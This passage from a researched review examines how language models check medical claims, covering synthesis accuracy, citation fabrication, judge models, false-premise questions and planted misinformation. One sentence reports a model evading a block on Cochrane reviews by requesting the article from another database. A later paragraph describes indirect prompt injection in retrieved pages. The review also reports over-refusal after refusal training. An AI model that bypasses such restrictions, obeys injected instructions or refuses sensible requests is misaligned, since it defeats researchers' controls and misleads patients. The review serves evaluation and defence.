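| All assumptions hold | 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.93 |
| Two of the three papers report the same trial | 0.74 | 0.56 to 0.98 |
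| True effects vary between trials (standard deviation of 0.20 on the log scale) | 0.74 | 0.54 to 1.02 |
| A fourth trial of the same size, left unpublished, found a risk ratio of 1.22 | 0.84 | 0.69 to 1.02 |

In the second row, a verifier that missed the duplicate would report the narrower interval from the first row. In the last row, a verifier would need to search trial registers to learn that the fourth trial existed.

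Language models struggle to combine study results even when they are given all the studies. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, along with the studies behind each answer. The models had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with a treatment, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. DeepSeek V3, the most accurate, agreed with the reviewers on 62% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60%. All the models tended to avoid the answer "uncertain effect".

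DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when each study on its own pointed to the review's answer, but only 41% when none did. The three trials above would fall into the second group. But the team used DeepSeek V3 to decide what each study showed, so that group also contains studies the model misread. The models also often saw only abstracts. Telling them to consider each study's design, population and level of evidence did not solve the problem.

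### Eight models and 17 causal hypotheses

In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recognise unsupported causal claims. Their 17 hypotheses came from earlier research on why people with diabetes return to emergency departments. One was that poor circulation in the leg veins causes chronic foot ulcers. Four clinicians had assessed the hypotheses, and 11 of the 17 counted as supported. The researchers prompted each model to say whether published evidence supported the hypothesis and, if so, to list three papers, each with its link, title, abstract and a supporting quotation.

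The eight models each judged 17 hypotheses and got 9 to 14 right, an accuracy of 0.53 to 0.82. Always answering "supported" would score 0.65. The models correctly identified only 17% to 50% of the hypotheses that were not supported (specificity 0.17 to 0.50). Five models answered "supported" to 16 of the 17 hypotheses, and each got only one more right than if it had always answered "supported".

Two annotators also checked the papers that the models cited:

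| Model | Correct answers (of 17) | Papers cited | Real papers | Real papers that support the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 45 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemini Pro | 12 | 48 | 28 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 48 | 26 | 18 |
| Gemini Flash | 12 | 48 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen | 12 | 46 | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral | 12 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 46 | 17 | 9 |

The models cited 369 papers. Only 103 (28%) existed, and only 67 of those supported the hypothesis. A correct answer did not mean that a model had found the evidence for it. Llama gave the most correct answers but cited only one paper that supported any of them, and Mistral was right 12 times without citing a real paper.

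The specificity figures are very uncertain because they rest on so few unsupported hypotheses. One correct rejection out of six is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to 64%. The prompt may also have biased the models toward agreeing, since it had them imagine a researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis". GPT-4o's results are also inconsistent. Its scores imply it answered "supported" about nine times, which would allow at most 27 papers, but the table lists 46.

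Ahmed and colleagues conclude that current language models cannot yet be fully trusted with this task, but they tested older models, most of which apparently answered without searching. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts on AI evaluations similarly generalise from the model tested to AI as a whole.

### Rating risk of bias and certainty

In published studies, agreement between models and human reviewers on RoB 2 ranges from near-chance to near-perfect. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) uploaded trial reports to four chatbots in spring 2025 (*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*). Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer the RoB 2 questions for trials from one Cochrane review (*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*). Cao (2025) introduced otto-SR, which automates most of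 the work of a systematic review (*Automation of systematic reviews with large language models*). The table shows agreement on the overall rating for the first two studies and the published RoB 2 figure for otto-SR.

| Study | System | Agreement with the human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nyrhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 | Kappa of 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Weighted kappa of 0.81 |
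| Cao | otto-SR | Gwet's AC2 of 0.98 |

Some of this range comes from the use of different agreement statistics. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for a near miss, such as "some concerns" instead of "high risk", while the plain kappa in the first row gives none. AC2 also gives partial credit and, unlike kappa, stays high when most ratings fall into one category. Gemini's ratings in the first study scored 0.13 on kappa and 0.45 on AC2.

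The human ratings also differed in quality. Nyrhi and colleagues used published ratings unchanged, and they note that trained reviewers using RoB 2 typically agree with each other at a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20. Even an excellent model would score poorly against such ratings. Cao's team first had people adjudicate the original ratings without knowing their source, which should make them a more reliable standard. The four chatbots that Nyrhi and colleagues tested did better on RoB 1, the older version of the tool, with kappas of 0.27 to 0.39.

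Three of those four chatbots were usually too strict on RoB 2 and found at least some concerns in most trials, but they were poor at identifying the trials that reviewers had rated as high risk. ChatGPT o3 identified 55% of these and Gemini 5%. When assessing guidelines, models appear too lenient. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of earlier research, describes two studies in which models gave guidelines higher quality scores than human appraisers did.

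GPT-5's overall rating exactly matched the reviewers' for 91% of the ratings that Liang and colleagues compared, but exact agreement within the five areas was only 42% to 71%. The team then searched each trial report for passages that backed the model's answers and found support for just 64% of them. The search may have missed some support because it returned five short passages per question, and an answer such as "the report gives no information on this" is hard to back with a quotation. Another weakness is that GPT-5 itself judged whether the passages were sufficient. When the team reduced the model's reasoning to the minimum, accuracy on a simplified two-way scale fell from 89.5% to 77.7%.

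Automating GRADE is at an earlier stage. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes a proof-of-concept tool that does part of the rating. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool whose first version applies decision rules under human oversight. The team was still evaluating those rules and planned to add generative AI later.

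### Automating the whole review

The best results for automation come from otto-SR. According to the UBC Wiki, it used GPT-4.1 to screen papers and o3-mini to extract data. In screening, it found 96.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers, and was about as good at excluding the rest. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for the researchers. Cao reports that otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which would traditionally take about 12 work-years.

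The updated abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that the system found 114 eligible studies for these 12 reviews, compared with 64 in the originals, although some of the extra studies may simply be newer. In the updated analyses, the results of two reviews became statistically significant and those of one lost significance. Two people had checked the system's output before these analyses, so the results show what the system can do with human help.

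Results like these may also somewhat overstate how well models perform. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies with 440 tests of models on review tasks. In 99.8% of the tests, the researchers who ran them did not report fixing the test data before adjusting their prompts. Many may have done so without mentioning it, but readers can't rule out that the prompts were tuned to the test data.

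Drawing conclusions seems harder for models than screening papers or extracting data. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) gave models the title of a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) and had them write its conclusion. A panel of three models, including o4-mini, which was also being tested, scored the results out of 5, and its scores closely tracked those of human raters. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.10 from the title alone, 2.90 when it also reasoned step by step, and 3.16 with the abstracts of all the pooled studies. When the researchers reversed the findings in every abstract, the score fell to 1.01 because the model adopted the false findings. Ha and colleagues count this as a failure, but a verifier is supposed to follow its evidence, and it would need an outside source to discover that every abstract was wrong.

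Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, let models search the web for answers to more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews. They blocked the reviews themselves, so that the models had to work from other evidence. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the block by remembering a review's identifier and requesting the article from another database, and the team then closed the gap. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 of 0.337, based on this version of precision:

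precision = share of the answer's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)

Suppose an answer states ten facts, of which the review supports five, contradicts one and does not mention four. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it covers 40% of the review's conclusions, its F1 is 0.42, although only one fact in ten conflicts with the review. The low scores therefore mean that the answers' content differed greatly from the reviews', not that two-thirds of their facts were false. Consumer tools, including Google AI Overview and OpenEvidence, scored between 0.361 and 0.522 with the reviews available to them, and sometimes contradicted the reviews.

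### Summaries that claim too much

Many systems summarise studies before comparing them with a claim, and a summary can turn a narrow finding into a broad one. Peters and Chin-Yee cite a trial of dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. The trial investigators concluded that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". A verifier working from that summary could support a safety claim that was not in the investigators' conclusion.

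Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on whom it applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained a broad conclusion.

| Text | Simple request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
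|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Across all the abstracts in the study, summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. The study also compared summaries of 100 full medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries by experts at NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

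These counts include some harmless changes. Changing "surgery was associated with fewer cancers" to "surgery is associated with fewer cancers" could be enough for a summary to count as broad. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether other research justified the broader conclusions, so the figures measure how faithful the summaries were to the text, not how many would mislead a patient.

*Faithful by Design* (2026), which included a newer model, found related problems in summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three regularly added claims that were not in the trial record and tended to present results favourably. They were better at reporting the statistics, though often imprecise.

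## Citing and explaining the verdict

A reader who doubts a verdict can judge it only by its citations and explanation. Suppose someone asks whether cranberry juice prevents culture-confirmed urinary infections in women. A verifier returns "supported", cites the 2016 juice trial and gives that trial as the reason for its verdict. The trial exists, but it found almost no difference in culture-confirmed infections, so it does not support the verdict. If the verifier would have returned "supported" without the trial, the explanation is wrong too. The verifier also omits the trial of 319 women, in which infections came back slightly more often with juice than with placebo.

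Checking an answer therefore means asking whether the cited paper exists, whether it supports the sentence, whether the explanation gives the actual reason for the verdict, and whether the answer omits contrary evidence. A verdict can be right even when its citation is bad. The 2023 Cochrane review did find a benefit for women with recurrent infections, though for cranberry products in general. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a source may support a sentence and still be inadequate for the person asking, perhaps because it is out of date or studied different patients.

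### References written from memory

A citation can be fabricated, meaning that the publication does not exist, or unsupported, meaning that the publication exists but does not support the statement. A program can easily check whether a paper exists, but that check alone can miss nearly all the bad citations. When the two Gemini models in Saqlain's test had to cite PubMed numbers from memory, 327 of the 335 numbers belonged to real papers, but only three of those papers were relevant to the claim. The citation for one claim about immune signalling was a paper called "The proper eyeglasses for children". PubMed assigns its numbers roughly in order, so almost any plausible number belongs to some paper. When the models could search PubMed, 67% of the papers they cited were relevant, and they almost never cited a paper that was not in the search results.

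A full reference gives a program more details to check. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with the PubMed records and found that 49.34% were correct in every detail. Small typing errors counted as mistakes, so the rest were not all fabricated. But the test did not check whether the cited papers supported the claims, so the share of useful citations could be well below 49%.

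### Auditing GPT-4o and GPT-5

Jin and colleagues used Med-V1, their small model for comparing claims with abstracts, to check for both problems. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions under seven citation instructions. Five asked for ordinary reference styles, such as Vancouver or APA, and the other two asked only for a PubMed number or a DOI (a permanent identifier for an online article). GPT-5 paired each claim with its citation, and a PubMed tool looked up the cited papers. Med-V1 then judged whether each paper the tool found at least partly supported the claim. The table shows how often Med-V1 found no support.

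| Citation instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary reference styles | 42.8% to 55.8% | 44.9% to 53.0% |
| DOI only | Above 80% | 47.5% |
| PubMed number only | 96.3% | 85.7% |

These percentages exclude citations that the tool could not match to a paper. With ordinary styles, it matched 45% to 83%. Jin and colleagues count the rest as fabricated, which is probably too strict, because a wrong year or a paper outside PubMed could also prevent a match. If 70% of citations match and half of those support the claim, only 35 in every 100 citations lead to a supporting paper.

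GPT-5 made 19 to 36 claims per answer, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o. In the ordinary styles, a similar share of each model's matched citations failed to support the claims they were attached to, so GPT-5's longer reference lists mainly gave readers more to check.

Med-V1 itself made these judgements, and it saw only titles and abstracts. Its accuracy on the full dataset from which the questions came was about 75%. The effect of such errors on the results depends on how often the judge is wrong in each direction:

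measured unsupported share = (true share × sensitivity) + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Here sensitivity is the share of unsupported citations that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of supporting citations that it accepts. If both are 75%, a measured 43% corresponds to a true share of about 36%, and a measured 56% to about 62%. The errors largely cancel out when the true share is near half, unless Med-V1 mostly errs in one direction, which is likely when the supporting details are in the full paper.

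### Citation errors in clinical guidelines

People also cite papers that do not support what they write. Jin and colleagues ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 statements from clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025, each with a single citation. It flagged about 2,700 (roughly 5%) as partly or strongly contradicting the cited source. Two reviewers examined 100 flags and confirmed 32. The false alarms included badly worded claims, mistakes by Med-V1 and cases where the abstract did not contain enough information.

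Of the 32 confirmed errors, 17 were about whether a treatment works. One guideline stated that exercise before knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the pilot trial it cited found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks.

The precision of Med-V1's flags was 32%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 42%. If that rate holds for all the flags, roughly 860 of them are real contradictions, or 1.5% of the statements. This is closer to a minimum than an estimate of all human citation errors, because the reviewers did not check unflagged statements and the figure leaves out citations to papers that neither support nor contradict the statement. The flags would be useful to an editor who can check three to find one error, but they are too unreliable for correcting guidelines automatically.

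The 1.5% can't be compared with the 43% to 56% for GPT-4o and GPT-5, because that range also counts papers that don't address the claim. Med-V1 found at least partial support for 54.2% of the guideline statements. The test used for the two models would therefore count about 46% of the guideline citations as unsupported, which is within the models' range. Guideline writers may cite papers more loosely than readers assume, but many of their statements probably rest on details missing from the abstracts. If so, the figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are also too high.

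### When models search or quote

Giving a model a search tool mostly stops it from fabricating sources, but the sources it cites may still not support its claims. SourceCheckup, a system for auditing the sources that models give for medical answers, splits each answer into statements and compares each statement with its sources. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an early test of five models on 1,200 questions. Four of the models often gave web addresses that did not work, but the one that searched first did not have this problem. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the published SourceCheckup study, at least half of the responses were not fully supported by their sources.

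A single unsupported statement makes a whole response fail. If each of the ten statements in a response independently has a 93% chance of being supported, only about 48% of responses will be fully supported (0.93 to the power of 10).

Newer models also often cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with web search on 130 research questions about general topics. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the facts attributed to them. Searching more made this worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

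Onweller and colleagues blame information overload. Their scoring method may also have contributed, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. A model that cited only the last fact in a paragraph could lose points for all the others. The questions were not specifically medical, so these percentages may not apply to health claims.

Zhang and colleagues tested a stricter format in which the model must quote the words that support each claim. They gave 14 models relevant sections of heart and diabetes guidelines and 222 invented clinical questions. A program checked whether the quotations were genuine, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether they fully supported the claims. When a quotation supported only part of a claim, DeepSeek also looked for the missing evidence in the sections given to that model. The table shows results for six of the models,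 as percentages of each model's claims.

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Fully supported after searching for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

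Most of the failures involved details that the quotation did not cover. Claude Opus 5 advised a pregnant woman to take 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation confirmed the dose and the purpose but not the timing, although a clinician might well know that the advice is sound.

Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so its quotations had more to support, but it also scored lower on sentences of similar length. Most models improved when the prompt stated that the quotations must support every point. This suggests that the low scores were partly due to the instructions and that much of the missing evidence was available to the models. However, the conditions were favourable because Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the questions from the guidelines, which should therefore have contained the answers.

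### Three systems that work sentence by sentence

*MedCite* is a system that attaches citations. It first retrieves papers for the question, and the model writes an answer that cites them. It then searches PubMed again for each sentence, has a language model choose among the results, and merges the two sets of citations. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, measured citation recall, the share of statements that their citations together fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support at least part of the statement. These are the results for GPT-4o on BioASQ:

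| Method | Correct yes/no answers | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search first, cite while writing | 92.6% | 53.9% | 57.3% |
| Write without searching, then find citations | 87.7% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| MedCite | 92.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

Writing without searching gave less accurate answers but much better citations than citing while writing. A search for one specific sentence can find a paper that matches it, even if the sentence is a poor answer to the question. Good citations are therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct. MedCite helps some models less than others. With UltraMedical, a small medical model, its precision on BioASQ was 45.4%, compared with 62.2% when the model wrote first and found citations afterwards.

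Exact wording mattered in the second search. For a sentence about chlorotoxin, embedding search returned a paper on calitoxin, a different toxin. In a test with Llama 3 8B, citation recall was 77.5% with keyword search and 65.9% with embedding search.

*MedRAGChecker* checks answers that another system has written. It splits an answer into short claims, and three small models judge each one against the retrieved passages. It then looks the claim up in a knowledge graph, a database of relations between drugs, diseases and side effects. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, give the example "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". The retrieved passages did not mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction, and the small models gave the claim a 93% probability of support. The graph gave it 5%. The system combines the two using log-odds, the logarithm of p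 / (1 − p):

combined log-odds = w × (log-odds from the text) + (1 − w) × (log-odds from the graph)

A weight (w) of about 0.26 reproduces the published result for this example. The log-odds of 2.59 and −2.94 then combine to about −1.5, or a probability of 18%, so the system rejects the claim. It uses the graph this way only when the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3. Without this rule, a graph that lacked the relevant entry could override good evidence.

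Adding the graph improved the verdicts modestly. Ji and colleagues report that, on claims where it changed the result, people agreed with 69.8% of the combined verdicts and 63.4% of the text-only verdicts. These figures add up to more than 100%, but two opposing verdicts cannot both match the same human label, so the sample must have included claims on which both versions agreed. The graph corrected 31% of the verdicts in the sample, and the other figures imply that it turned about 25% from right to wrong. The small models were also poor at spotting contradictions, with an F1 of 41.3 for that verdict when graded against GPT-4.1's labels.

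*VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten PubMed abstracts, and a small model writes an answer with a PubMed ID after each claim. A DeBERTa classifier then compares each claim with the cited abstract, and the interface colours the claim green for supported, orange for partly supported, red for contradicted or grey for uncited. Training the small model on answers by GPT-4 Turbo reduced invented PubMed IDs from 26 to 3 and answers without references from 165 to 5 across 908 questions.

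The classifier was 89% accurate on 122 pairs from SciFact, compared with 80% or 81% for three GPT-4 models. Its training on other SciFact examples gave it an advantage. According to the paper's abstract, it beat GPT-4 on HealthVer, but the published comparison uses the SciFact pairs, and its accuracy on HealthVer was only 52%. In a test of the whole system, the F1 score for contradictions was between 0.12 and 0.24. The red warnings, which matter most for safety, are therefore the least reliable part of the display.

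### Whether the explanation gives the real reason

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually determined the verdict. A convincing explanation may not be faithful, because a model can reach a verdict from memory and then write a justification. In Saqlain's test, the models that answered from memory were right 55% and 59% of the time, but almost all the papers they cited were irrelevant, so those papers can't have been the reason for the correct verdicts. Ahmed and colleagues likewise found that Mistral answered correctly 12 times without citing a real paper.

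An explanation can also be better than the verdict. Jin and colleagues' reviewers found 61 real mistakes in their samples of errors from the two versions of Med-V1. In 42 of them, the model interpreted the evidence correctly but reached a conclusion that was illogical or contradicted its own reasoning. A reader might catch such a mistake by reading the explanation as well as the verdict.

Citation recall and precision do not measure faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects how the system reached its answer. When MedCite finds a paper after the model has written a sentence, the paper may fully support the sentence, but the model did not use it to write the sentence. The paper can therefore be described as a source that the reader can check, but not as the reason for the answer. Similarly, when evidence from MedRAGChecker's graph outweighs the text, an explanation that mentions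 only the text leaves out the deciding evidence.

Developers can also test an explanation by running the verifier again with the evidence removed or reversed. If the explanation names one trial as decisive, removing only that trial is a weak test. When three trials support the same verdict, removing one may not change the verdict, even if the verifier used all three. Developers would also have to remove all three together.

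### Evidence that the answer leaves out

An answer can omit the studies that disagree with it even when every citation is genuine and accurate. Sentence-by-sentence checks cannot detect this, because they cover only the papers the answer cites. Measures such as MedCite's can even discourage balance. If an answer cites one trial in favour of a claim and one against it, the opposing trial counts as an error and precision falls to 50%, but removing that trial raises it to 100%. A fairer measure would let the answer state the opposing result in a separate sentence and cite the trial there.

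An answer can leave out relevant evidence that the model was given. On ten questions that people checked by hand, VerifAI's writing model cited 67% of the relevant abstracts it had received, and GPT-4 Turbo cited 62%. The omitted abstracts may not have contradicted the answers, and a concise answer doesn't have to cite every paper. But a reader cannot tell from the citations whether the model left out a duplicate or the one large trial that found no effect. For the reader to know, a verifier would need to search for evidence against its own verdict and report what it found.

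### Using one model to check another

Most of these results depend on one language model judging another's citations, and the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 citations are unsupported and the judge misses 20% of such cases. If its errors are unrelated to the writer's, it accepts two of the ten. But if five of the ten rest on a false claim that both models have learned, the judge may wrongly treat the cited passages as support and accept all five. It would also miss one of the other five, for a total of six.

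Several of the tests are partly circular in this way. Ji and colleagues trained MedRAGChecker's small models on GPT-4.1's labels and graded them against more labels from GPT-4.1, a problem they acknowledge. Košprdić and colleagues found that their classifier was more accurate than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but they used those models' labels as the answer key when they tested the whole system. Med-V1 was trained partly on output from GPT-4o-mini and then used to audit GPT-4o. In Zhang and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the judge and one of the 14 models under test. Checks with two other judges found no sign that it had favoured itself, although judges from different companies can still share errors.

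Comparing a judge with people shows how far to trust it on a particular task:

| Comparison | Model and human (kappa) | Human and human (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all of a statement's citations together (MedCite) | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, each citation separately (MedCite) | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, claims and quotations (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.81 and 0.86 | 0.85 |

In the MedCite study, the much smaller Mistral 7B agreed with doctors better than GPT-4o did on whole statements (0.62), so a larger model is not automatically a better judge. DeepSeek is newer than GPT-4o, but it also had an easier task, because it compared a claim with short quotations instead of whole abstracts. The two people who did the labelling in the DeepSeek study also wrote the paper, and they labelled only 70 cases, so outside clinicians might agree with DeepSeek less often.

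Human spot checks are most informative when they cover both what the judge accepted and what it rejected. Saqlain's relevance judge, a Qwen model, marked 21 of 25 relevant papers as relevant and none of 25 mismatched ones. It therefore probably missed some of the useful papers that the search-enabled models cited. In the guideline audit, people checked only the statements that Med-V1 had flagged, which revealed its false alarms but not the errors it missed. Checking a sample of the other 54,000 or so statements could considerably change the audit's findings. If 2% of those also contradicted their sources, Med-V1 would have missed nearly 1,100 errors, more than the 860 or so it probably found.

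## Misleading wording, planted falsehoods and retracted studies

A verifier can search well and cite accurately but still give a wrong verdict because some of its material is false. The falsehood may be in the user's wording, a document the verifier reads, or its language model's training data. People plant some falsehoods on purpose, but an honest misunderstanding or a discredited paper can cause the same errors.

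### Questions that assume the answer

Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen (paracetamol), so neither can be safer than the other, but a patient who doesn't know this might ask a chatbot why acetaminophen is safer. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how five models respond to such requests, using 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name. In an earlier test, all five models had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly, so a lack of knowledge about the names can't explain why a model complied with a request.

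The table shows how many of the 50 requests each model did not comply with. For the results in the last column, the prompt allowed the model to refuse and reminded it to recall the facts about the drugs.

| Model | No extra instructions | Allowed to refuse and reminded of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | At least 33 |

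When the models were given permission to refuse but no reminder, GPT-4 turned down 32 requests and GPT-4o 31, while the Llama models hardly changed. Llama 3 8B failed to give the correct reason in 33 of its refusals. Such refusals wouldn't help a patient who needs to know what is wrong with the question.

These requests were for an explanation, not a verdict. A model that will write a paragraph on why acetaminophen is safer may still answer correctly when asked whether the two drugs are the same. A verifier should therefore restate the request as a neutral claim before checking it. The reminder is harder to use in practice, because someone has to know in advance which fact the model should recall. Chen and colleagues accept that this won't work across the huge range of possible requests.

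Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of refusing such requests. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 and Llama's from 30 to 99. The training also carried over to requests about singers, writers and places. But when given 20 sensible requests, the trained GPT-4o mini failed to comply with 5 and Llama with 8. The team regards this as a good balance, since the models always explained their refusals. Refusing sensible requests this often would be a serious fault in a verifier, but 20 requests are too few to measure the rate well, since five refusals are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in ten to nearly half.

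All five models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones still have the problem. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 often corrected a patient's false assumption and then gave advice that relied on it. Sambara and colleagues give the example of someone who finds a small bump under their armpit and asks for the best lymphoma treatments. A verifier could correctly mark every treatment on a chatbot's list as "supported", although nothing suggests that this person has lymphoma.

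### A false line in a hospital note

The documents that a verifier reads can mislead it too. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues gave 20 models false medical statements in more than 3.4 million prompts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, describes three sets of texts. For one set, two doctors took real hospital discharge notes and inserted a single false recommendation into each. The other two sets were 140 health myths from public forums and a collection of invented cases that two doctors had validated.

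With a neutral prompt, the models accepted the false content nearly a third of the time overall and almost half the time in the discharge notes, even though the prompt asked them to identify incorrect or fabricated information. They accepted far fewer of the forum myths and few of the falsehoods in the invented cases. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this advice, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a Mount Sinai press release about the study.

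Larger models usually did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false content on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. According to a comment from *The Lancet* in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, models trained on medical text did consistently worse than general ones, and GPT-4o was the least susceptible. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so current models may well do better.

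Omar and colleagues also presented each falsehood with ten kinds of bad argument. Most lowered acceptance or made no significant difference. Appealing to popularity (roughly, "everyone knows this works") lowered it the most, with models accepting the falsehood in about one prompt in eight. Only the appeal to authority and the slippery slope, which warns that one small step will lead to disaster, raised acceptance overall.

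A bad argument may help a model detect that something is wrong. But all the texts contained false information, so acceptance would also have fallen if the arguments made models more likely to reject true and false statements alike. To show that the models became better at telling true from false, a study would need to put the same arguments around true statements.

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, says in the press release that a claim's wording affects these models more than its correctness does. Reuters draws a similar conclusion in its headline, *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). This is plausible, but comparing hospital notes with forum posts doesn't establish it, because the two sets contained different claims. The forum myths included rectal garlic, which is easier to recognise as nonsense than a note's advice to avoid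 citrus before laboratory tests. The false line in a note also sits among genuine recommendations. A fairer comparison would put the same claim in both settings.

A verifier can reduce this risk by taking each recommendation out of the note and searching for evidence on it separately. This removes the official setting, but the claim must keep its medical details. Mount Sinai reports that the team wants developers to use its dataset as a stress test and to add checks against outside evidence. The study did not test whether such checks would have caught the false recommendations.

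A web page or other document can also contain instructions, such as to ignore contrary studies, and a model may follow them as if they came from the user. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* calls this indirect prompt injection and describes it as often a more pressing risk than corrupted training data for systems that retrieve documents. Developers can limit the damage by isolating retrieved content from the rest of the system and checking where it came from. Neither measure helps if the document states something false but contains no instructions.

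### Research that someone made up

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about it. In the preprints they thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and in at least one they wrote "This entire paper is made up". In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot still called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said that too much blue light causes it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

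Some of these answers were replies to questions that named the disease. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out. The experiment shows that a chatbot can pick up an invented disease from very little text, but it doesn't show how often this would mislead a patient.

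It also can't show how the disease got into the answers. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to demonstrate how text from the web ends up in training data. But the chatbots were repeating the name within months, which is fast for training, and some could search the web. If they found the preprints that way, checking the sources could have stopped them from repeating the name. Searching further for the name might not have helped, because there is no real research on a made-up disease to contradict the fake papers.

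Reading the whole paper doesn't always reveal a fake either. In *Use of large language models to identify pseudo‐information*, Schmitz (2025) gave four chatbots a parody genetics paper that a journal had published under the name of the cartoon character Yosemite Sam. A journalist had written it to expose journals that will print anything. Schmitz asked the chatbots for a critical scan in August 2024 and tried 20 reworded versions of the request ten days later.

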